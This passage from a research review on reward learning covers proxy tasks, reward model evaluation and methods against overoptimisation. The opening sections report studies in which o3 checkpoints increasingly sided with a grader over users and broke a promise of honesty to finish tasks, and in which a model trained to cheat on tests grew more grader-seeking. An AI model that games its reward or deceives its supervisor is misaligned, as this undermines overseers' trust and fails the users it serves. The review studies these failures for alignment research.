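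A model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on made-up documents that described opposite preferences. In one set, for example, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and in the other set these are swapped. Any difference in how the two copies then behave shows how much the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise that it is being tested.

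They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its work only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
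|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version mostly followed the grader, sometimes acknowledging the conflict in its reasoning. It had broken the promise about as often before reading any documents, so most of the documents' effect came from the belief that honesty was rewarded.

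Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader against users or developers also rose on average during the run. Behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two parties against each other with no grader involved, which makes it less likely that the rise was only due to later versions absorbing the documents better. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

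The o3 run shows what can happen in one company's training, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Its main training signal did not come from a reward model of people's preferences, so the size of the effect in runs that rely on one is unknown. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make a model reward-seeking, and researchers need to find out which features of training cause it.

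Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure, since *Physics of RL* hypothesises that it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a model trains for 10,000 steps on 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind, such as citing sources, is reinforced in about 100 steps, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000. With 1,000 kinds of task, the habit is reinforced in only about 10 steps, but working out what the grader rewards can still help in all 10,000. In the toy model behind the hypothesis, enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

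If that is right, it complicates the usual remedy for a wrongly learned preference, which is to add cases that have the wrong feature without the right one, or the reverse. Varied tasks can teach a model that length is not quality, but they can't teach it to distinguish serving the user from pleasing the grader unless, in some of those cases, the grader avoids its usual errors and rewards what serves the user. The added variety may also make pleasing the grader easier to learn than serving the user.

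## When have learned preferences carried over, and can this be predicted?

Preferences learned on a proxy task sometimes carry over to the real one. Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) recorded how people put together a small practice model, then used the recordings to predict how the same people would build a model aeroplane (*Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*).

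### From a practice model to an aeroplane

A robot that fetches parts and tools needs to know what a worker will do next. Workers prefer to do the steps in different orders, and demonstrating that order for every new product takes time. A short practice task could replace these demonstrations if workers' preferences carry over to the new product.

Nineteen graduate students built both models. The practice model took 6 steps and about four minutes, while the model aeroplane took 17 steps and about nine minutes. The students planned their preferred order before each task, and nobody told them that one order would be used to predict the other.

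The two models have different parts, so knowing that someone fits the long bolt last doesn't help predict when they will fit the propellers. Nemlekar and colleagues therefore described each step by features that any assembly has: whether it uses the same part as the previous step, whether it uses the same tool, and how much physical and mental effort it takes. The students rated the effort of every step in both models.

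Some people like to get hard steps over with and others put them off. To represent this, each kind of effort e adds to a step's reward as follows:

w_early × (1 − t) × e + w_late × t × e

Here t is the share of the task already completed. Someone who leaves hard work until last has a high w_late. For a step with effort e = 5, t × e is 0.5 when the task is 10% complete and 4.5 when it is 90% complete. Because t is a share rather than a number of steps, the same weights work for short and long tasks.

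The learner found the six weights that best explained the order of each student's steps on the practice model. It then predicted, at each point in the aeroplane assembly, that the student would take the step leading to the highest total reward.

| Prediction method | Accuracy | Steps right out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among possible steps | 54.3% | 9.2 |
| Same features, random weights | 82.8% | 14.1 |
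| Same features, weights from the practice model | 86.6% | 14.7 |

The learned weights did significantly better than random ones, but the improvement was only about two thirds of a step per aeroplane. Most of the improvement over guessing came from the features, which helped regardless of the weights. The personal weights were clearly useful at the first step, where students had three options. The method predicted 11 of the 19 choices correctly at that step, and guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time.

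Shared features made this transfer possible, but the method failed when two features coincided in the practice task or a relevant feature was missing. One student preferred to leave physically hard steps until the end. The last three steps in that student's practice order also took more mental effort than the first three, so the learner inferred a second preference that the student didn't have and got two steps of the aeroplane wrong. Another student left a propeller part until last, probably for fear that the propellers would break during later steps. The six features didn't include fragility, so the learner couldn't have predicted this.

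No robot acted on the predictions, so a wrong weight led only to a wrong guess, and no policy was searching for the sequences that the weights overrated.

### Asking which movements look alike

Nemlekar and colleagues had to decide in advance which features mattered. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a separate proxy task to find out. People watched three movements of a robot arm and picked the two most similar. Two paths may look different even though both keep a mug close to the table and far from a laptop. Someone who cares about those distances will call the paths similar, whether they want the mug near the laptop or away from it.

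A network learns to turn each movement into a short list of numbers, so that similar movements get similar lists. If a person picks A and B as the similar pair and C as the odd one out, the loss is

max(d(A,B) − d(A,C) + m, 0) + max(d(A,B) − d(B,C) + m, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two lists and m is a margin. Suppose m is 1, d(A,B) is 0.5, d(A,C) is 2 and d(B,C) is 1. The first term is 0, because C is already far enough from A. The second is 0.5, so training moves B closer to A or further from C.

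A reward model then takes these lists as input and learns one person's preferences from ordinary comparisons. Several people can share the same network, since it encodes what matters to them but not what they want.

Bobu and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm whose movements each consisted of 2,037 numbers, though only four features mattered. With 1,000 similarity answers, the resulting reward models predicted new comparisons better than models prepared in any other way they tried, but this advantage was absent with 100 answers. Preparing the network on preference comparisons often worked worse than leaving it untrained, probably because the network learned features that merely correlated with the first people's preferences.

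Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 comparisons. The network trained on their similarity answers was about twice as good as an untrained one at predicting the two features that mattered, and it led to significantly better predictions of people's preferences. It worked almost as well for a person whose similarity answers it had not been trained on.

These gains were much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to judge three-dimensional movements on a flat screen or to weigh one feature against the other. The researchers had also told participants about both features and given them preferences to act out, such as keeping the arm high because there was smoke in the kitchen. The study is therefore good evidence that similarity questions can convey known features to a robot, but weaker evidence that they can reveal unknown ones.

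### Who designs the proxy task?

In their survey of robot learning, Bobu and colleagues define this goal in general terms. A robot's representation, meaning its internal description of a scene, is aligned with a person's if a linear formula can recover the person's features from it. The definition also subtracts a penalty for each extra number in the description, because irrelevant details can lead to spurious correlations. A raw camera image therefore scores badly even if it contains everything the person cares about.

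In an experiment the survey reviews, people taught a robot one feature at a time. This cut the error in recovering what mattered to them to about a third of what it was with raw input. But when the learned features were noisy, they were no better than raw input.

Designers can reduce the work for users by inventing exercises that need no human answers. But someone still has to find exercises that bring out the right features, and Bobu and colleagues warn that "we now trade hand-crafting features for hand-crafting proxy tasks".

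The warning also applies to the aeroplane experiment. Nemlekar and colleagues chose the features by hand and used pilot studies to refine the practice model. The model included a step for every combination of high and low physical and mental effort. The researchers could design it this way because they knew a lot about the real task. Developers of a general chatbot don't know all the tasks it will be used for, so they need some other way to tell whether a preference will carry over.

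### Forecasting the result of training

The direct way to judge a reward model is to train a policy on it and see how good the policy is, but this is too expensive to repeat for every candidate. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for cheaper tests that predict the result. They call these tests proxy tasks as well, because they stand in for a training run.

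Some of the tests used 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Others used questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, and measured how well a reward model distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

To find out which tests work, Frick and colleagues trained nine policies from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one for each of nine reward models. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored them. The researchers paired each reward model's top-scoring answer with one of the others and trained the matching policy on these pairs with DPO. They then put the policies on Chatbot Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes.

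Five of the nine policies scored higher than the starting model, and the other four scored slightly lower. The best policy was 38 points ahead, which on the site's scale means winning about 55% of votes against the starting model. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy, so reward model size was a poor predictor of the scores.

The best predictor was simple accuracy, the share of individual votes that a reward model predicted correctly. Its correlation with the policies' final scores was 0.77, rising to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. How well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots overall had almost no correlation with the final scores, and results on RewardBench, an older benchmark, were negatively correlated with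 them.

With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures on the same nine results, so the best measure's correlation is probably somewhat inflated.

### Weak or strong?

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a "weak" link between reward model accuracy and policy performance. The researchers, a different team from the one that studied hurried raters, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs.

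For each pair, they optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, then calculated

gain in gold score from optimising the proxy / gain in gold score from optimising the gold model

A ratio of 1 means the proxy was as useful as the gold model. The correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

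The two teams described their results differently, but the correlations they found were almost identical, at 0.75 and, for Frick and colleagues, 0.77. A correlation of that size accounts for a bit more than half of the variation between policies. It is useful for ruling out bad reward models, but two models with similar accuracy can still produce quite different policies.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. The models were 74.1% and 74.7% accurate on one benchmark. A policy trained with the first kept improving, but one trained with the second collapsed on a range of tests while its reward kept rising.

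The second model often chose the right answer for a bad reason, such as preferring a comforting reply because it used bullet points. On the same benchmark, 59% of its correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the first model. Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22–0.38 with the resulting policies' performance, depending on the benchmark. The correlation was 0.92–0.96 when they counted a choice as correct only if its reason was also sound.

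This test is promising, but the figures come from only about seven reward models. Lai and colleagues had trained two of them specifically to give sound reasons. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

### A benchmark that works for best-of-n

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested 113 reward models. For most of the benchmark, the models had to pick the one good answer out of four, in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Each model then chose among 16 answers to each question from seven other test sets. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

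The results for reinforcement learning were different. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO on 17 of the reward models, starting each policy from the same model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good ones.

Some of the top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. Developers had built these from a different version of the language model than the policy. For example, a reward model built on Tulu 3 or Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly for training a policy built on the other, even though both versions come from the same base model. Performance also dropped, though less, when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model, instead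 of using the finished reward model.

For each policy, they reported the best version saved during training. This is a fair way to compare what reward models can achieve, but it leaves out any decline after the peak.

### Why the correlations differ

| Experiment | Reward models | Optimisation | What judged the result | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Votes on Chatbot Arena | 0.77 |
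| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | Best-of-n | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | PPO | Another reward model | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Mostly tests with known answers | 0.87 |
| Lai and colleagues | About 7 | Reinforcement learning | Tests of several skills | 0.22–0.38 |

Part of the difference is statistical. If the reward models in an experiment are all about equally accurate, accuracy can't explain much of the difference between their policies. Suppose the correlation is r across a varied group of models, and the accuracies in a second group are spread only u times as widely. With an even scatter around the trend, the correlation in the second group is

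r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Halving the spread lowers a correlation of 0.87 to about 0.66, and reducing the spread to a quarter lowers it to about 0.40. Malik and colleagues' 113 models varied widely, but accuracy on one of Lai and colleagues' benchmarks ranged only from about 73% to 76%, so we would expect a low correlation there even if accuracy matters a great deal. Developers usually face a similarly narrow range, because they are choosing among models that are all fairly good.

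How well an accuracy test predicts results also depends on the optimisation method. The test is closer to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning, where the reward model has to score answers from a policy that training has changed. Wen and colleagues found that pairs of middling and poor answers best predicted best-of-n results, while pairs of very good and middling answers best predicted results for PPO, a reinforcement learning method. This is probably because PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring answers. When they replaced some of the test prompts with reworded ones, accuracy became a worse predictor of PPO results, but its predictive power for best-of-n changed less.

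### The same error can hurt one policy and help another

A theory in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* helps to explain why even a good test of a reward model can fail to predict the result of reinforcement learning. In its simplest case, training raises or lowers an answer's likelihood in proportion to

probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

Suppose a policy writes a mediocre bridge summary 60% of the time, a poor one 39% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0.6, 0 and 1, so the policy's average reward is 0.37. With perfectly accurate scores, the push towards the mediocre summary is 0.6 × 0.23, or 0.138, while the push towards the excellent one is 0.01 × 0.63, or 0.0063. The policy therefore moves towards mediocre summaries first and may keep writing them for a long time.

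Suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre summary 0. The average score falls to 0.01, the push towards the mediocre summary becomes slightly negative, and the push towards the excellent one rises to 0.0099. The error lowers the reward model's measured accuracy, because the model no longer ranks mediocre above poor, but it speeds up learning for this policy. It would make much less difference for a policy that already wrote excellent summaries half the time.

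The theory also predicts that errors on answers the starting policy almost never writes will hardly affect the result, but these answers must be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts. If training continues for long enough, an answer like the slick one in Gans's example, which the starting policy writes once in fifty attempts, is too common for this to hold.

Weighting each mistake by how much it is expected to harm a particular policy usually predicted the outcome better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes weak. The proofs show that the quality of a reward model depends partly on the policy it will train. But they assume a simplified policy and a single prompt, so they don't establish why lineage mattered so much in Malik and colleagues' results.

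### What the successes have in common

Preferences carried over when the later cases resembled the earlier ones in the features that mattered. The aeroplane and the practice model both involved part changes, tool changes and effort, but the prediction failed when a student thought about fragility. With language models, the prompts must also be similar and, for reinforcement learning, so must the model behind the policy. *Personalized RewardBench (2026)*, which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with policy quality than those of other benchmarks, for both best-of-n and PPO.

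Most of the successes also involved little or no optimisation. Nemlekar and colleagues only predicted people's next steps, and the participants in the similarity study only compared movements that already existed. Best-of-16 is fairly light optimisation. Strong optimisation can succeed too, as the best policy that Malik and colleagues trained with PPO beat a comparable one trained with DPO. But that reward model matched its policy, and the researchers could measure the results and pick the best version.

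In the robot experiments, researchers also knew which features to look for. This is harder to know for language models. Checking the reasons a reward model writes might help, if those reasons are what determine its choice.

None of these conditions guarantees success. According to the theorems on test error and regret, a reward model can do badly even when its accuracy is high. These experiments indicate only that such failures are less common when the conditions hold.

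### A vote is also a proxy task

Of the language model experiments, only the one by Frick and colleagues had people judge the finished policies. But voting on Chatbot Arena is itself a proxy task, because the voter reads two answers and picks one, usually before relying on either.

The most successful predictor was based on votes from the same website as the votes it predicted. Frick and colleagues measured accuracy on earlier votes, took 7,000 of their 8,000 training prompts from the same source, and then counted new votes. Their correlation of 0.77 shows that agreement with old votes predicts new votes. This is real transfer because the policies and their answers were new, but the voters were doing the same task both times.

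Some of what carried over may have been a preference for a certain style. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final scores for features such as length and formatting, the vote-based tests predicted the adjusted scores slightly less well, while the tests based on correct answers did as well as before. The correctness tests were already the weaker predictors, since people don't always vote for the correct answer.

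Most of the tests that Malik and colleagues used have known answers, so they don't depend on anyone's first impression, but a bridge summary has no known correct answer. Preferences can also reverse between a proxy task and a real decision, as they did with the plates of food. A developer who picks a reward model for its accuracy on votes can reasonably expect the summariser to win more votes. To find out whether officials make better decisions about the bridge, the developer would have to give them the summaries and compare their decisions.

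## What makes a learned preference more likely to carry over?

Developers could compare officials' decisions to see whether a preference had carried over, but only after building the summariser. Before then, they can make a preference more likely to carry over by changing the task they give people, how they infer preferences from it, or how they optimise the summariser for those preferences.

### Choose cases where people could decide either way

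Having people make the real decision can bring a proxy task closer to the real one. If labellers decide whether to close a bridge, their decisions can reveal how they weigh closing a sound bridge against leaving a dangerous one open. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that decisions reveal this tradeoff only if the cases are uncertain.

Suppose closing a sound bridge costs 1 and leaving a dangerous one open costs 9. Someone who wants the lowest expected cost closes the bridge when the probability of danger is at least

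c = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1

A person who thinks closing a sound bridge is as bad as leaving a dangerous one open would close a bridge if it had more than a 50% chance of being dangerous. Someone whose threshold is below 30% would make the same choices about bridges that are certainly dangerous or certainly sound, so those cases can't distinguish the two people. A bridge with a 30% chance of being dangerous can, because only the second person would close it.

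The number of decisions needed to locate the threshold c depends on how many cases fall near it. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes 74 decisions to locate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near c are a tenth as common, it takes 738.

The method tolerates some mistakes by the decision-maker. A doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate doesn't make the best possible decisions, but an observer who knows that the doctor looks only at these can still work out the doctor's threshold. An observer who doesn't know what the doctor ignores needs to see more decisions and make an extra assumption.

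Laidlaw and Russell didn't test any of this on people. Their proofs assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that people minimise expected cost. A labeller deciding whether to close an imaginary bridge may also accept risks that an official deciding about a real one wouldn't.

### Ask which features mattered

A comparison label doesn't include the reason for the choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) collects the reason too, in a task where mushrooms differ in six features, including colour, smell and weight. Someone who prefers mushroom A to mushroom B and says that colour and smell mattered implies that the other four features didn't. A learner can therefore swap any of those four between the mushrooms and keep the label. If the mushrooms differ in all four, one answer produces 15 more labelled pairs. These pairs break up correlations that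 could lead a reward model to learn the wrong feature.

In the user study, 36 people answered 30 questions each. One group of 12 only compared mushrooms, another also compared them feature by feature, and a third did both and described which features mattered. The third group's answers produced the most accurate reward models, especially when few features counted. The second group took longer than the first and found the task harder, but the third group did not, even though it had the most to do. With 12 people per group, the results on effort may be due to chance.

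The researchers also told participants how much each feature was worth, so the study doesn't show that people can identify what drives their own choices. The method is harder to apply to text. Swapping the weights of two mushrooms is easy, but making a short summary longer without changing anything else requires rewriting it.

### Collect labels from the people who use the answers

Hired labellers judge answers to other people's questions. Users know what they wanted to find out, but nobody checks whether they are paying attention when they click. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users answers from two models, one stronger than the other, and modelling their choices as

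P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 0.5 + η × (μ − 0.5)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user picks the stronger model's answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, then over 50 choices a fully attentive user picks the stronger model's answer 37 times on average, and someone who clicks at random picks it 25 times. Developers can therefore estimate attentiveness from the choices alone and discard the labels of careless users.

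Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. In the main experiments, discarding the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained policy's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points. But all the simulated users' preferences came from a single reward model, so none of them had unusual tastes. A real user who carefully chooses the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, and the filter could discard their labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when μ differs between them.

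Most users never give a rating, so *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded mouse movements, and estimated gaze from webcams, while 59 paid workers talked to language models. On 695 comparisons, reward models given only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time. A model that used mouse and gaze data reached 64%, mainly because people read further into answers they liked and spent longer on them. The gain is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the comparisons, including the test comparisons. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%.

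Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences and had GPT-4.1 mini score the answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions that used mouse data raised the average score by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the webcam estimates of gaze were noisy.

Mouse data are easy to collect from real use, but this model learned to predict comparison labels, not whether an answer later helped anyone. Reading time also resembles engagement, which was a poor proxy for users' preferences about political tweets in Twitter's algorithm. A policy optimised for reading time could learn to hold people's attention, although in this experiment the answers became about 11% shorter. Users also still label answers before seeing the consequences, unless developers add something like hindsight simulation.

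### Train people to answer as the model assumes

When people don't choose the way a learner assumes, developers can change the assumption or try to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests the second option with the delivery-van task, in which people may judge a clip by the reward collected (partial return) or by how good the decisions were (regret).

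In one study, researchers showed some people each clip's partial return or regret, and taught others to calculate it. Both interventions made people's answers fit the preference model based on that quantity significantly better. The researchers asked a third group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" These rewordings had small effects, and only the effect of the first was significant.

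Training carried over only partly to a new game with a spaceship. People who had learned to use partial return still did so, but training in regret had no measurable effect there, perhaps because calculating regret had tired the people trained in it. In a version of the task with random tunnels, rewording the question to steer people towards one model shifted them significantly towards another. Apart from the experiment that displayed the numbers, each group had only nine or ten people.

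Such training may change the preference it is supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people express a fixed reward function. That was true in their experiments, because they had told participants what each outcome was worth. Outside the laboratory, people may form their preferences as they answer, in which case the training helps determine what they prefer.

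Answers that fit the preference model better also don't guarantee a better learned reward. People trained to use partial return gave answers that matched the partial return model more closely, but the rewards learned from those answers led to worse driving than the rewards learned from the untrained group's answers. The researchers attribute this to the model having difficulty identifying a unique reward.

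Developers should therefore judge training by whether people's answers predict what happens on the real task. They could ask labellers which summary they would want if they had to decide about the bridge, but wording the question this way may not be enough. Buçinca and colleagues asked a similar question on their proxy task, and most people still chose the design that was less popular on the real one.

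### Treat a stated objective as evidence

Better inference can help when the real task includes something that nobody considered during training. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and avoids grass. She doesn't think of lava, so she gives it no penalty. A robot that follows the function literally will drive through lava if that route is shorter.

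In inverse reward design, the robot treats the function as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that she probably wrote a function that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(stated reward given true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the resulting behaviour in training)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Suppose β is 1 and the training map has two routes, one over six squares of dirt and one over four squares of grass. Each square the robot crosses lowers the reward by 1. The designer can write a function that sends the robot over the dirt or one that sends it over the grass, and she writes the one that sends it over the dirt.

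If she dislikes grass enough that each square of it lowers a route's value by an extra 2, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12, so she would choose the dirt function more than 99% of the time. If she doesn't mind grass, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and she would choose it only 12% of the time. Her choice is therefore about eight times as likely if she dislikes grass, so the robot learns something about her view of grass. It learns nothing about her view of lava, because neither route contains any and her choice is equally likely whatever she thinks of it.

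Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that lava squares each add 10 to its reward or each subtract 10, and it must choose between a route with three squares of lava and one with seven squares of dirt. The lava adds nothing on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the lava route, which has an expected reward of −3, compared with −7 for the dirt route. To avoid the lava, the robot must also plan for the worst case, in which the lava route is worth −33.

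In simulations, this combination of inference and worst-case planning kept robots out of lava much more often than following the stated reward did. It also helped when two sensors agreed during training but disagreed about lava, because the robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, the robot saw only raw measurements and had no feature for lava. The method still worked well when the reward came straight from the measurements. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the robot considered only rewards that were weighted sums of the measurements, and the designer's reward no longer had that form.

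A robot that is cautious in this way also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The experiments used simple rewards and no human designers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by letting her write a separate reward for each training environment and then combining them. The method assumes that, given what she wants, the reward she writes for one environment doesn't depend on those she writes for others.

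Both methods rely on the designer's judgment about the cases she considered. In the bridge summary example, they could make a system cautious about a kind of report that nobody had labelled. But they would not correct the labellers' taste for smooth summaries, since the labellers expressed it on the training reports.

### Use several reward models and distrust disagreement

Developers can also make the optimisation more cautious. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. Suppose these models give a slick summary scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give a full summary 2.8. The slick summary has the higher average, 3 to 2.8, because one model overrates it. They tested two scores more pessimistic than the average. One is the lowest of the five, which favours the full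 summary by 2.8 to 2. The other is the average minus a multiple of the variance. With a multiple of 0.5, the slick summary's score drops to 1, while the full summary's stays at 2.8 because the models agree on it.

They tested these scores against a gold reward model. With best-of-n, neither pessimistic score led to overoptimisation, even with 12,500 answers to choose from. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with single reward models, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Plain averaging still led to overoptimisation with the noisy labels.

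Under reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced the decline, but stopping it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

An ensemble of reward models can only detect errors on which its members disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that policies still exploited errors shared by all the reward models. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when the members differed only in the final training stage, as in the ensembles used by Coste and colleagues.

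*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding reward models to an ensemble removes their independent errors but makes the policy converge on any bias they share. Suppose every model overrates smooth summaries by 1 point and also has an independent error of about 1 point. Averaging 100 models shrinks the independent error to about 0.1 but leaves the bias at 1. Pessimism, which lowers scores where the models disagree, hardly helps either, because the models agree on the bias.

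### Label what the policy writes now

New labels can correct a reward model on the answers a policy has learned to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested this by retraining a reward model with examples of the exploits found during an earlier run. The retrained model was about as accurate as the old one on test comparisons.

A policy trained on the new model still got better and then worse on a separate evaluation, while its reward kept rising. It had found mostly different exploits. One correction was not enough, so the paper recommends detecting and penalising exploits throughout training.

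Frequent relabelling may still help despite this result, since it should catch each new exploit sooner. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that repeated rounds would help, though they didn't test this. But new labels based on the same hurried clicks would repeat the same mistakes about what the official needs.

### Penalise unfamiliar situations as well as unfamiliar actions

The usual KL penalty compares the actions of the trained policy with those of the starting policy, but small changes in action can add up over a long task. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated insulin controller that learns to give slightly less insulin because the proxy rewards saving money. Its individual doses look normal, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore proposes penalising changes in how often the policy reaches each situation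 and takes each action there.

They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the ratio of each option's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. If the new policy always writes an answer that the starting policy writes once in a million times, the KL divergence is only 13.8, but χ² is about a million. KL's weak penalty on rare answers is also why it fails with heavy-tailed errors.

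If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the starting policy. In Gans's three-answer example, r is 0.88. A policy that always writes the full summary has a proxy gain of 0.97 and a χ² of 1.04, so its true gain must be at least 0.55. Always writing the slick summary has a higher proxy gain, 1.25, but its χ² is 49, so the bound no longer guarantees any true gain. Maximising the right-hand side instead of the proxy therefore leads to the full summary rather than the slick one.

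The table gives the true reward in four tests, using the best penalty weight for each method. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
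| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

The new penalty helped most with glucose, where the usual one did not improve on the starting policy. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, penalising situations and actions is the same as penalising actions alone, so the only real change is the switch to χ², which made little difference. Covering situations as well as actions matters more for agents that take many steps. The researchers needed the true reward to choose the best penalty weights, although developers who can estimate r can use the theorem to get a suggested weight.

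*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) goes further by optimising against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In several environments, this method did better than that of Laidlaw and colleagues on worst-case results, which it was designed to improve.

### Why caution and better labels can't replace each other

Cautious optimisation can't correct labels that measure the wrong thing. The correlation r in the theorem has to be with the true reward, which for a bridge summary means what the official needs. If the labellers' clicks reflect smoothness instead, r might be 0.3 rather than 0.88, and the guarantee for the full summary then disappears even though the policy, reward model and penalty are the same. If r is zero or negative, the theorem doesn't apply at all. A stronger penalty or early stopping would limit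 the damage by keeping the policy close to where it started, but developers still wouldn't know how to improve it.

Better labels raise r, but the learned preference can still fail to carry over. Even when r is 0.99, the theorem guarantees an improvement from a policy that always writes a one-in-a-million answer only if the proxy gain exceeds 141 standard deviations. Tien and colleagues trained robots on error-free labels, and the robots still often failed.
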